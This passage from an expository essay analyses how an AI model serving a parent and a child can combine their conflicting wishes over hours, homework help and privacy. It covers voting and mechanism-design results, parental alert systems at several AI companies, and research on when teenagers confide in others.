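A child who always wants 0.2 more than needed, as in the capped-help example, fails Feng's conditions. On the easiest night, the parent's and child's ideals should add up to exactly $t$, but they add up to $t + 0.2$. With a single regime of 0, such a child would do better by refusing to offer any amount below 0.4, for the same reason that the parent earlier refused any amount above 0.8. Full discretion for the assistant is stable only if the child's disagreement with it disappears when little help is needed. That may be true of a child who wants extra help only under pressure, but not of one who would always rather do less work.

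### Parents who care about the whole result

The assumption that each principal cares only about its own part fits parents worst. In the example above, the parent is content once the assistant has chosen the right base level, however much help the child's menu adds. Real parents care about how much of the essay the child wrote, which depends on both parts.

Changing this assumption alone upsets the equilibrium. Suppose the parent cares only about the total and thinks the right total is 0.1 less than the assistant does. With regimes of 0 and 0.5, the assistant always provides $t$, and the parent loses $0.1^2 = 0.0100$ every night. If the parent lowers the higher regime from 0.5 to 0.3, this caps the total at 0.8 but still lets the assistant provide any total up to that limit. The parent's expected loss falls to about 0.0087. A child who also cared about the total could respond by allowing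 larger additions, and the parent could then cut the regimes again.

Feng's results for principals who care about the whole outcome require the agent to choose consistently. If it picks a pair of options, it must still pick that pair after someone removes options it didn't choose. With such an agent, a modified version of Feng's method works. Each principal solves its own problem with the agent's choice rule built in, and menus that solve all these problems together are an equilibrium.

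If the agent chooses at random, the requirement is stricter. Deleting some options must leave the relative chances of the others unchanged, a condition that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. If the assistant picks three options with chances of 50%, 25% and 25%, and someone removes the first, it must pick each of the others half the time. Each principal must also do at least as well by offering its full menu as it would if it could offer each type of agent only the option meant for that type.

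An agent that is never indifferent between two outcomes is automatically consistent. This doesn't apply to the assistant in the delegation model, because its preferences depend only on the total. It is indifferent between a regime of 0.5 with an addition of 0.2 and a regime of 0.3 with an addition of 0.4, which both total 0.7, although the parent or the child may care a great deal which one it picks.

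Consistency is a lot to assume of a human agent such as a tutor, since nobody can choose how a tutor will respond to unfamiliar menus, but a software designer can write the rule. For example, an assistant that always chooses the highest available regime among equally good pairs is consistent, because deleting a pair it had passed over never changes its choice. An assistant that breaks ties in favour of whoever offered more options is not consistent, because deleting an unused option can change whom it favours.

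Feng also proves a partial converse. In any equilibrium with a consistent agent that doesn't randomize, each principal's menu contains a smaller menu that solves that principal's own problem, given the other principals' full menus. A designer can therefore look for these smaller menus, although unused options outside them may still matter.

Feng proves the equilibrium with regimes and discretion only for principals who each care about their own part, and none of these results extends it to parents who care about the total. A designer who wanted to offer families a few regimes with free choice inside them would have to specify what the parent and child each want from the whole result, set the assistant's rule for breaking ties, and check whether either could gain by changing their menu.

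## Budgets, weights and exaggerated preferences

An assistant has to find out what a parent and child each want before it can weigh their wishes. Truthful schedules worked in the menu auction because each side paid for what it got. If nobody pays, either side can exaggerate without penalty, and a rule that looks fair when both are honest may give a quite different result when they aren't.

### Splitting the difference

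Suppose the assistant asks the parent and the child for a closing time and takes the average. The parent wants 9 p.m. and the child wants 11 p.m., so honest reports give 10 p.m. But a child who expects the parent to say 9 p.m. can say 1 a.m., which brings the average to 11 p.m. The parent then says 8 p.m., the earliest time the assistant accepts, and the average falls to 10:30 p.m. The child replies with 2 a.m., the latest time the assistant accepts. The average is 11 p.m. again and the parent can't go any earlier, so these reports are an equilibrium in which the child gets the closing time they wanted.

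According to *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), averaging generally works out this way. In equilibrium, if everyone's ideal time is different, at most one person reports anything other than the earliest or latest time allowed. Anyone who reports a time in between gets their own ideal. People can reach the equilibrium by taking turns to answer each other's latest report, without knowing what the others really want.

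The child wins here only because of the permitted range. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) shows that with two equally weighted people, the equilibrium is the median of three values, their two ideals and the midpoint of the permitted range.

| Permitted reports | Midpoint | Parent reports | Child reports | Closing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. to midnight | 9 p.m. | 6 p.m. | midnight | 9 p.m. |
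| 8 p.m. to midnight | 10 p.m. | 8 p.m. | midnight | 10 p.m. |
| 8 p.m. to 2 a.m. | 11 p.m. | 8 p.m. | 2 a.m. | 11 p.m. |

A programmer who chose the range without much thought would have settled the family's dispute. Unequal weights have a similar effect. If the child's report counts for a third and the range runs from 8 p.m. to 2 a.m., the closing time falls a third of the way along the range, at 10 p.m., instead of at the midpoint, 11 p.m.

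Averaging is still popular. Li and colleagues mention that it gives better estimates when people are honest, gives extreme views a voice, and is easier for the public to understand than the alternatives.

### A default that neither can move

The assistant can remove the reason to exaggerate by taking the median of the two reports and a default fixed in advance. Suppose the default is 10 p.m., the parent wants 9 and the child wants 11. If both report honestly, the closing time is 10. The parent can't make it earlier by saying 8 or even 6, and naming a time after 10 would only make it later. The same is true for the child in the other direction. Either person can change the result only by reporting a time on the other side of it, which moves it away from what they want. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, meaning that nobody gains by misstating what they want.

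Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that this is essentially the only way to do it. As *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) states the theorem, a rule for $n$ people is strategy-proof, Pareto efficient and treats everyone equally only if it takes the median of their $n$ reports and $n-1$ fixed values. For a parent and a child, there is one fixed value, the default.

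Pareto efficiency would require the assistant to stay open until 3 a.m. if parent and child both wanted that, even though the company might not. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) gives the version that doesn't require efficiency, which allows $n+1$ fixed values, or three for a family of two. If these are 9 p.m., 10 p.m. and midnight, the assistant never closes before 9 p.m. or after midnight, whatever parent and child report, and neither has a reason to exaggerate. A provider floor can take this form.

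Moulin's theorem requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite time and likes other times less the further they are from it in either direction. A child with an essay due might not have such preferences. Suppose the child would most like to stop at 11 p.m. with the essay finished, would otherwise rather stop at 9 p.m. and sleep, and would hate to stop at 10 p.m. with the essay half written. If the child honestly reports 11 p.m., the result is 10 p.m., the child's last choice. Reporting 9 p.m. gives 9 p.m., so the child does better by lying.

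Even with single-peaked preferences, the family still has to agree on the default. If the default is 9 p.m. or earlier, the assistant closes at nine, and if it is 11 p.m. or later, the assistant closes at eleven. A parent who sets the default will choose nine and win this dispute, as they would under a precedence rule. If parent and child each propose a default and the assistant averages the two, they will exaggerate their proposals instead of their preferences. Under the median rule, the family can at least see the default and argue about it, whereas averaging hides it in the range of permitted answers.

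### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

The median rule works for a single scale such as time. No rule works as well for closing times, homework help and privacy together, for any wishes a family might have. Gibbard proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973). His theorem covers every procedure in which the outcome depends only on what people choose to do or say, and not on chance. Suppose at least three outcomes are possible and people may have any preferences among them. If everyone always has a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best whatever the others do, then one person decides alone.

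The theorem still allows some strategy-proof procedures. One is a precedence rule that lets the parent decide everything. A vote between only two options can also be strategy-proof, as can the median rule if some preferences are ruled out. Under other procedures, someone's best move will sometimes depend on what the other person does, but that doesn't mean they all work badly.

Chance offers limited help. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that strategy-proof schemes are random mixtures of two kinds of scheme, those in which only one person can affect the outcome and those limited to two options. Tossing a coin to decide whose wish counts is one such mixture. In the homework example, a coin toss between no help, worth 8 to the parent, and full answers, worth 7 to the child, gives the parent 4 and the child 3.5 on average. Both would be honest under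 the coin toss, but they would be better off with guided help, which is worth 6 to the parent and 4 to the child and which the toss never picks.

### Learning from what people do

An assistant could infer what people want from what they do instead of asking them to report it. Much of the AI research on this uses assistance games, in which a robot acts for a person without knowing at first what that person values. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to a robot that serves several people and tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs. A single person has every reason to teach the robot accurately, but when it serves two people, each may gain if the robot misunderstands what they value.

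They tested this in a simulated grid whose squares had three kinds of feature. The robot watched each of two people move through the grid and inferred one set of goals from both. The second person cared about the first two features almost equally. If the first person cared only about the first feature, the second person did best by moving honestly. If the first person cared only about the third feature, the second person did better by moving in a way they would never have chosen alone.

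A follow-up paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), gives a formula for misleading a robot that matches the average of the behaviour it has seen. With two people, each should aim to show twice what they want minus what the other shows. The child who wanted 11 p.m. and answered 9 p.m. with 1 a.m. was using the same formula. Counting hours from noon, $2 \times 11 - 9 = 13$, which is 1 a.m.

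Misleading behaviour may have a cost, though, which a false report doesn't. In the follow-up paper, person $i$ chooses the behaviour $\tau_i$ that maximizes

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i\bigl(g(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})\bigr),$$

where $R_i$ is the person's payoff, $g$ is what the robot does after watching everyone, and $\beta$ is how much the direct consequences of the person's own behaviour matter. If payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to $M$, honesty is a dominant strategy whenever $\beta > M$. In the simplest case, with one action each, a misleading action costs the person at least $\beta$, and the robot can't repay more than $M$.

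Suppose the child controls the closing time for 14 nights, after which the assistant sets it from what it has seen. Typing "1 a.m." loses the child nothing, but staying up until then leaves the child tired, a loss of 3 a night. Getting the assistant to close at eleven instead of ten is worth 2 a night. If the assistant keeps the new time for a week, exaggerating loses the child 42 and gains 14. If it keeps the new time for 100 school nights, the loss is still 42 but the gain is 200. Learning from actions that burden the child therefore protects the assistant from exaggeration when it learns for a long time and then applies the result briefly, and most families would want the opposite. The parent also has few comparable ways to demonstrate a wish, because the burden of an early night falls mostly on the child.

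Watching what people choose also misses compromises. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with three options, worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. The middle option has the highest total value, but neither person would ever choose it. They propose letting people choose repeatedly and carrying out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before, which reveals second choices.

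The earlier paper also assumes that each person's payoffs across all the options add up to the same total. This assumption determines how much a parent's strong feelings count against a child's, and observing the family can't show whether it is right. LaCroix (2026) similarly argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that conflict among principals is a matter of governance, because better engineering can't determine whose interests should count.

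### Five marks a month

None of these rules lets the child say that tonight matters more than usual. But if saying so helped, the child would say it every night. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) solves this by linking many decisions and limiting how often each person can make that claim.

Suppose a month has 20 school nights. Five are important to the parent and five to the child, with each set falling independently of the other. Each person values getting their own closing time at 3 on an important night and 1 on an ordinary night, and values a 10 p.m. closing half as much. Before the month begins, each marks exactly five nights. If only one of them has marked a night, the assistant closes at that person's time. Otherwise it closes at 10 p.m.

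| Who marked the night | Average number of nights | Closing time | Parent's total | Child's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the parent | 3.75 | 9 p.m. | 11.25 | 0 |
| Only the child | 3.75 | 11 p.m. | 0 | 11.25 |
| Both | 1.25 | 10 p.m. | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| Neither | 11.25 | 10 p.m. | 5.625 | 5.625 |
| **Total** | **20** | | **18.75** | **18.75** |

Closing at ten every night would give each of them 15, so both gain from the marks. Both also have a reason to be honest, because a mark is worth more on an important night. A mark moves the closing time from 10 p.m. to the time that person prefers, or from the other's preferred time to 10 p.m. Either way, the person gains half of what the night is worth, or 1.5 on an important night and 0.5 on an ordinary one.

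In the general version, people report how much they care about each decision, and their reports must match the expected frequencies. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of linked decisions grows, every equilibrium comes close to the efficient result they aimed for. This requires no payments and no comparison of the parent's satisfaction with the child's. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) later loosened a bound in the original paper's definition of approximate truthfulness.

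A month is rather short for this kind of budget. If each night has a one-in-four chance of being important, the number of important nights will typically differ from five by about two, and the child will have to waste marks or leave important nights unmarked. The share of forced misstatements falls inversely with the square root of the number of decisions, so a four-month budget would halve it.

The theorem also assumes that the decisions are independent and that someone knows how often important nights occur. But exams come in clusters, and the parent may care most about sleep on exactly the nights when the child most wants to study. The result extends to decisions made one at a time only if people are patient, and some 15-year-olds are impatient enough to use all five marks in the first week.

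Another problem is that the child can leave. Jackson and Sonnenschein let people withdraw only from all the linked decisions at once, but a child with another chatbot can switch to it only on the nights they lose.

### Credits and bargaining skill

A more flexible budget lets people spend more on some nights than on others. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) notes that schemes using fake money already allocate university courses on a large scale. But a flexible budget also favours the more skilful bidder. Suppose the parent and child each have 100 credits to spread over 20 nights, and whoever bids more on a night gets their way. A parent who doesn't want to think about it bids 5 every night. A child who guesses this bids 6 on each of 16 nights and wins all 16.

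A lottery gives less skilled players more protection. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) describes a scheme in which people spread credits over several items, and their chance of getting each item is roughly proportional to the credits they put on it. The child's 6 credits against the parent's 5 would win about 55% of the time, so the same plan would win about nine nights, and the child would have done better by copying the parent. Marks also protect less skilled players, since a parent who marks honestly averages 18.75 however cleverly the child plays, unless the child can guess which nights matter to the parent.

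Marks suit disputes where losing on one night does little lasting harm, so some matters shouldn't be in the budget. If marks could switch off alerts about serious danger, a child in trouble would save them for the night when the parent most needed to know. A parent could likewise give way on bedtime for a month and spend the saved marks on reading a private conversation, which the child can't make private again.

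### Mixing two texts

For homework, the assistant might combine the wishes of parent and child in the text itself. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step they give every possible next token a probability. In 2023, researchers at Google and the University of Chicago proposed selling advertisers influence over these probabilities. In their auction, described in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), each advertiser supplies a language model and a bid. The auction combines the models' probabilities, using weights that depend on the bids, then draws a token and repeats. In a demonstration with an invented resort and an invented airline, changing the bids shifted the text smoothly from favouring one, to advertising both, to favouring the other.

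Suppose a family's assistant mixes two models. The child's model gives full answers, and the parent's model, which has three quarters of the weight, gives only hints. At each of ten points in a reply, the child's model has a 20% chance of giving away the answer, and the parent's model has none. The mixture then has a 5% chance at each point, so about 40% of replies contain the answer. Mixing can work for an advertisement, which can mention both a resort and an airline, but it doesn't work for hints, because a reply that contains the answer is no longer a hint.

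Dütting and colleagues also consider averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. A token that the parent's model rules out completely would then never appear, as the parent wants. But this method lacks the monotonicity that their incentive results require.

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, criticize the token auction because a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of what an advertiser has paid for. It is also easy to manipulate if advertisers can misrepresent their models. A child could certainly do that, by supplying a model that blurts out every answer. Their own auction generates whole replies and picks one at random, favouring replies that the participants value and that an ordinary reference model would be likely to give. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference model's probability of giving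 reply $y$ and $r_i(y)$ is what it is worth to participant $i$, the auction aims for probabilities proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\sum_i r_i(y)\Bigr),$$

where a larger $\tau$ keeps the result closer to the reference model.

Choosing among whole replies suits homework better, because guided help can be one of the candidates. The formula also provides some safety, because no bid can buy a reply that the reference model never gives. But a high enough bid can make a reply that the model gives once in a thousand times far more likely, so a company would have to remove dangerous replies before the auction. Honesty is a dominant strategy in this auction only because participants pay money. If a family used it without payments, parent and child would again have reason to exaggerate.

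### Who grants the budget

Someone has to choose a number before any of these schemes starts, such as a default, a weight or a budget. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) applies artificial money to repeated decisions about shared goods. Each person's budget is the number of rounds multiplied by a fixed share, which the scheme takes as given.

Equal budgets give a 15-year-old as much say over bedtime as the parent, which many parents would refuse. If the parent decided every night, the parent in the example above would get 30 and the child nothing, so the parent loses 11.25 by agreeing to equal budgets.

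An unequal budget may be easier to accept. Suppose the parent has a mark for every night and the child still has five. The assistant then closes at nine on 15 nights and at ten on the five that the child chooses. The parent's total falls only from 30 to 26.25, and the child's rises from 0 to 7.5. In effect, the parent keeps the higher rank and the child gets five one-hour extensions a month, perhaps more as the child gets older. But the parent has to leave the budget unchanged until the month ends. A child who expects to lose the remaining marks after a bad school report will use them straight away, whether or not those nights are important.

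## What the parent is told

An assistant can follow every limit a parent sets, such as closing at 9 p.m. and giving only hints on homework, without telling the parent anything the child typed. An assistant with no limits could also send the parent a copy of every conversation. A ranking that puts the parent first on hours and homework therefore doesn't settle what the parent may learn about the child.

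The parent may be able to read the child's full chats. A summary of topics reveals less, for example that the child asked about health this week but not what the question was. With alerts, the parent hears only if the company believes the child is in grave danger. The assistant may also tell the parent nothing, whatever the child confides, but this works only if it can keep one user's words from another, and language models don't always do so.

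### ChatGPT's alerts

Linked parents can't read a teenager's chats on ChatGPT, and the support staff at OpenAI can't provide a transcript even after an alert.

The first alerts, in September 2025, covered only self-harm. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that a teenager may be considering self-harm, and a small trained team reviews them and contacts the parent if it sees acute distress. OpenAI expected some false alarms but thought them better than staying silent. It was also working out when to contact emergency services, for instance if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

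In July 2026, OpenAI began notifying parents when it deactivates a linked account over violent threats or acts of violence. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says this informs parents of something serious while respecting teenagers' privacy. It quotes Vidhya Ramalingam of Moonshot, which works to prevent online violence, who argues that such notices let families step in early. The Swedish edition of the original announcement, OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), says in an English update that the notices should not apply to fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. In August, OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders.

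Trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before an alert goes out, though the review may differ when OpenAI deactivates an account. The alert briefly describes the type of concern without quoting the child, and may list sources of help. If a 15-year-old writes about hurting themselves after a fight with a friend, the parent may learn that there is a concern about self-harm, but not what the child wrote about the friend.

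OpenAI's principles for users under 18 list "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior" among the areas where the model itself should take extra care. The model should point the teenager to trusted adults, suggest safer alternatives and, if the danger is imminent, urge them to contact emergency services. So if a child asks the assistant to keep something dangerous secret, it should give them reasons to tell someone. The child still decides whom to tell, unless the reviewers alert the parent first.

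The alerts may not arrive when a parent would expect them. Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and had testers play four teenagers in crisis, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. All the conversations were explicit about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

Two other accounts, which testers used for weeks, each produced two alerts. The first account's alerts came before the August launch, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The second account's alerts came after the launch, both within an hour of testing on the topic, but neither included the time of the conversation. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one conversation is.

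OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the new test accounts hadn't been linked that long, but others had. Four alerts are too few to show what triggers one, but the missing alerts on the accounts with older links are hard to dismiss. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, ran the tests. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that the institute takes money from makers of some of the products it evaluates and says that the institute keeps editorial control.

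### Meta's topics and Google's app reports

Meta gives parents more information. Since April 2026, a parent who supervises a teenager's account has been able to see a list of the topics the teenager raised with Meta AI, the company's assistant, over the past week. Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains that the list holds at most ten topics, such as Academics or Relationships, and shows neither the teenager's messages nor the assistant's replies. A topic appears even if the assistant declined to answer, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026).

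The summaries can mislead because they are broad. When a teenager asks about one sub-topic, Meta shows the parent the whole topic with all its possible sub-topics. A question about a sprained ankle would presumably appear under Health and Well-being, which also covers emotional health and "substance use and recovery". Meta warns parents not to assume that their child asked about everything on the list, but a nervous parent may well wonder whether the question was about substance use.

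Meta also alerts parents about suicide and self-harm. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), software flags a chat and a person reviews it before an alert is sent. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta alerts the parent. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to extend them worldwide by the end of 2026. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services about conversations that suggest an imminent risk of suicide, as it already does for posts on Facebook and Instagram.

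Like ChatGPT's alerts, these reach only parents who have set up supervision. Josh Golin criticized the same limitation in Meta's earlier alerts about Instagram searches (Fortune, 2026).

Google's parental supervision mostly covers apps. Google says a parent supervising a teenager can see, among other things, which apps the teenager uses and for how long. The parent could learn that the teenager spent forty minutes with an AI app, but not what the teenager discussed with it. A child under 13 can use Google's Gemini assistant only if a parent turns it on, and Google emails the parent when the child first uses it. Google also tells these children that their parents can sign in to their accounts. A parent who does so can presumably read any saved chats.

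### When does a teenager confide?

Suppose that confiding something in the assistant is worth 3 to a teenager, for the advice or the relief, and that the teenager loses 10 if the parent learns of it. If $p$ is the chance of a report, the teenager expects

$$3 - 10p,$$

and so confides only if $p$ is below 0.3.

A parent who wants to know as much as possible might ask the company to report half of all confidences, but would learn more if it reported only a tenth. If the company reports half, the teenager expects to lose 2 by confiding and says nothing, so the parent hears nothing. If it reports a tenth, the teenager expects to gain 2 and keeps talking, so the parent hears roughly ten of every 100 things the teenager might confide.

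The gain from confiding varies between teenagers and between secrets, so suppose instead that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6, while the loss stays at 10. The teenager then confides a share $1 - 10p/6$ of all secrets, and the parent hears about a share $p(1 - 10p/6)$ of all secrets.

| Chance of a report | Matters the teenager confides | Matters the parent hears about |
|---|---|---|
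| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 83% | 8% |
| 30% | 50% | 15% |
| 50% | 17% | 8% |
| 60% or more | 0% | 0% |

The parent hears as much when the company reports a tenth of what the teenager confides as when it reports half. But at half, the teenager keeps five times as many matters from the assistant and gets no advice on them.

How much a report reveals also matters. Suppose a teenager gains 3 from confiding and loses $\ell$ if the parent finds out. The teenager confides when $p\ell < 3$. If the parent sees only a one-word topic, the loss might be just 2, and the company could show the parent every topic without stopping the teenager from talking. If a transcript means a loss of 10, the chance of the parent seeing it would have to be below 30%. This favors Meta's summaries, provided that parents don't respond to a topic like "Relationships" by interrogating the teenager.

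### What the model leaves out

In the model, reports are random, but companies try to pick out the dangerous cases. Under either company's rule, a child who is upset about a grade faces almost no chance of an alert, while a child in real danger faces a higher one. If a company reported 80% of grave cases, a teenager in grave danger with the original payoffs would expect $3 - 8 = -5$ from confiding. The alerts would therefore discourage the teenagers they are meant to help from confiding.

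The problem may be less severe in practice. A teenager in a crisis may gain far more than 3 from talking, and one who would gain 9 confides unless the chance of a report is at least 90%. Some teenagers would be relieved if a parent found out. Many conversations also start with something ordinary, before the child has thought about reports.

The largest omission is the cost of missing a real danger. The model counts how many confidences reach the parent, as if all were equally important. Let $M$ be the harm if nobody tells the parent about a real danger, $c$ the harm from a false alarm, and $q$ the probability that the danger is real. An alert is then worth sending if

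$$qM > (1-q)c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{c}{M+c}.$$

If $M$ is 990 and $c$ is 10, the company should alert the parent whenever the danger is more than 1% likely to be real. This supports Meta's decision to send alerts in ambiguous cases. But a false alarm may also stop the child from confiding in the assistant for a year or more, and a company that counts only the embarrassment of a mistaken alert will send too many alerts. If including this harm raises $c$ to 110, the threshold rises to 10%.

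The model also leaves out the teenager's other options, such as using another chatbot or opening an account with a false age. Semafor observes that teenagers have little incentive to give their real ages or connect a parent's account.

### Evidence from clinics and families

Doctors faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In a randomized trial published in 1997, *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, Carol Ford and colleagues had 562 students at three Californian high schools listen to a recording of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with exceptions in another, and didn't mention it in a third.

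With a promise of confidentiality, whether qualified or complete, 46.5% of students were willing to discuss sensitive matters such as sexuality, drug use and mental health, compared with 39% without one. The share willing to come back was 53% with no promise, 62% with the qualified promise and 72% with the complete one. An assistant that alerts parents only to grave danger is making a qualified promise, and in this trial the qualified promise raised willingness to come back about half as much as the complete one.

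These effects are much gentler than the model's sudden stop at 0.3. Most students would have kept sensitive matters to themselves even with a promise, and many would have talked without one. They were also predicting their own behaviour after hearing a recording. Still, the students were randomly assigned to hear different versions, so the promises probably caused the difference.

*Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (Diane Reddy and colleagues, 2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. It asked what they would do if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. Of the girls, 47% said they would stop using all the clinic's sexual health services, and another 12% would delay or give up some of them. About four in ten would have carried on as before, whereas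 in the model nobody confides when a report is certain. The girls had already chosen a clinic that would see them confidentially, so they probably cared about privacy more than most teenagers do.

Both studies concern what teenagers tell professionals. In *Parental Monitoring* (2000), Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr examined how parents learn about their children's lives. Earlier research had found that the children of well-informed parents get into less trouble, and many researchers had concluded that parents should keep closer track of their children. Stattin and Kerr pointed out that the usual questionnaires measured what parents knew, not how they had found out.

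"Parental Monitoring: A Reinterpretation" (Stattin and Kerr, 2000) reports a survey of 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. It distinguished three ways parents might learn about their children's lives: children volunteered information, parents asked, or parents controlled where their children went. Parents learned mostly from what their children volunteered, and this source was also the most closely linked to less delinquency, by both the parents' and the children's accounts. The study can't show that talking keeps children out of trouble, since children with little to hide may talk more. But it suggests that a parent who gains transcripts of a child's conversations with the assistant and loses the child's willingness to talk could end up knowing less.

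### The parents' case for more access

Many parents want to know more than ChatGPT tells them. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18. The researchers used a language model to write short exchanges between a child and a chatbot, and kept 12 that a separate group of four parents found realistic but disagreed about. The children in these exchanges asked, for example, how to open a door without a key or how to get only perfect scores. The researchers then asked the 24 parents what worried them and what they would want to know.

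Twenty of the 24 parents wanted alerts about worrying activity. Thirteen wanted full transcripts, one of them "so that I can see exactly what they're saying", and eight wanted summaries. Some wanted more than one. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often and preferred alerts. What parents wanted to see depended more on their child's age and personality than on the particular exchange, which suggests that a company could let parents choose once for each child instead of topic by topic.

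Parents have two specific reasons to want transcripts, beyond a general wish to know everything. The first is that software may misjudge what a child means. A child who asks how to open a locked door may have lost a key or may be planning to break in, and a parent can often tell which better than software can. Thirteen of the parents worried that the chatbot had missed what the child really meant. If a chatbot can miss that when replying, a similar system may miss it when deciding whether to alert the parent, and Common Sense Media's tests suggest the risk is real. The second reason is that a transcript also shows what the assistant said, including bad advice to a child whose own words would not trigger an alert.

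One reply, based on the confiding model, is that if parents had full access, the transcripts would soon contain little except homework. This reply is weaker for a seven-year-old, who is unlikely to think about who might read the chat, than for a 15-year-old with a second account. Another reply is that the child's conversations contain other people's secrets. If a friend tells the child about trouble at home and the child asks the assistant how to help, a transcript reveals the friend's story to an adult the friend never chose to tell.

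Driscoll and colleagues suggest a compromise in which privacy is the default and a parent who wants to see more must give a purpose and a time limit. After an alert, for example, the parent might first talk to the child, then see more of the conversations if necessary, and return to seeing less once the concern has passed. The company would tell the child about each change. The researchers interviewed only parents, so it is unclear whether children would accept this. The mock exchanges may also have made the parents more worried than they usually are.

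### Showing the child who is watching

The United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has a rule on parental monitoring in its Children's Code, which covers online services that people under 18 are likely to use. If a service lets a parent monitor a child's activity or track the child's location, it should give the child an obvious sign while this is happening, such as a lit icon. It should also explain its parental controls in terms suited to the child's age. The code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. Breaking it isn't automatically unlawful, but the regulator and the courts must take the code into account.

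The code doesn't limit how much a parent may see, but it says that constant monitoring can weaken a child's sense of having a private space, and that this matters more as the child grows up.

Meta's summaries fit the rule fairly well, because teenagers can see the same topics as their parents, and Meta suggests that parent and child look at the list together. It is less clear how the rule applies to alerts, since the company does the monitoring and only occasionally notifies the parent. A permanent icon might make a child think that a parent is reading everything, which would discourage the child from confiding things that would not have been reported anyway. A plain explanation of what triggers an alert and what it contains would probably serve the child better.

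Parents have their own reason to accept such a rule. Suppose the company secretly reports half of all confidences while the child believes it reports a tenth. On average, the first report comes with the second confidence. If the parent acts on it, the child realises the stated rate was false and stops confiding, so the parent has learned one thing. Under an openly stated rate of a tenth, the child keeps talking, and the parent learns roughly five of the next 50 confidences. The parent could hide the true rate for longer by never mentioning what the reports contain, but could then do very little with them. The exception is when the child's life is in danger, because a single report may then be all the parent needs.

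## A child's wishes, interests and growing authority

Rules for dividing up hours, homework help and information start from what the parent and child ask for. Whether a request should prevail depends partly on the reason for it and partly on how granting it would affect the child.

A child's wishes conflict with the child's interests when a 15-year-old asks for full answers to practice questions the night before a test. The child's interests conflict with the parent's own reasons when a father in a custody dispute demands transcripts to find out what his daughter says about her mother. A child's wishes can also conflict with a parent's own reasons when the child's interests are barely affected. For example, a mother who works nights may want the assistant's voice off in the afternoon so she can sleep, while her son would rather talk than type. The rule is for her benefit, but it is reasonable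 because she lives there too.

Parent and child can agree on something that is bad for the child. If the parent wants top grades and the child wants to be finished by eight, both may ask for full answers to every essay. The assistant would then provide them under either a precedence rule or a menu auction, and the result would be efficient in Bernheim and Whinston's sense, but the child wouldn't learn to write an essay. The parent's payoff includes what the parent believes is good for the child, but that belief may be wrong, so nobody's payoff necessarily includes what is actually good for the child.

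An assistant usually can't tell whether a rule is for the child's benefit or the parent's, since a parent might say "close at nine" to protect the child's sleep or to have a quiet evening. Requiring parents to explain each rule wouldn't help much, because they would soon learn which explanations the assistant accepts.

### The argument for putting parents first

Most people think the parent should usually prevail. Their argument might run as follows:

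1. Children lack some of the capacities needed to judge what is good for them.
2. Parents usually know their child better, and care more about the child, than anyone else who could decide.
3. Someone has to decide.
4. So when parent and child disagree, the parent's instruction should prevail.

The US Supreme Court relied on the first two premises in *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), a case about parents who commit their children to mental hospitals. It presumed that parents have judgment that children lack and that affection leads them to act in their children's interests. Even so, it required a neutral person to check that the child needed to be hospitalized.

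The premises hold up better in some cases than in others.

| | Child lacks capacity | Parent knows and cares most | Someone must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 6-year-old | Mostly true | Usually true | True |
| A 15-year-old | Truer of self-control than of reasoning | Usually true of caring, less so of knowing | True of hours, less clearly of homework |
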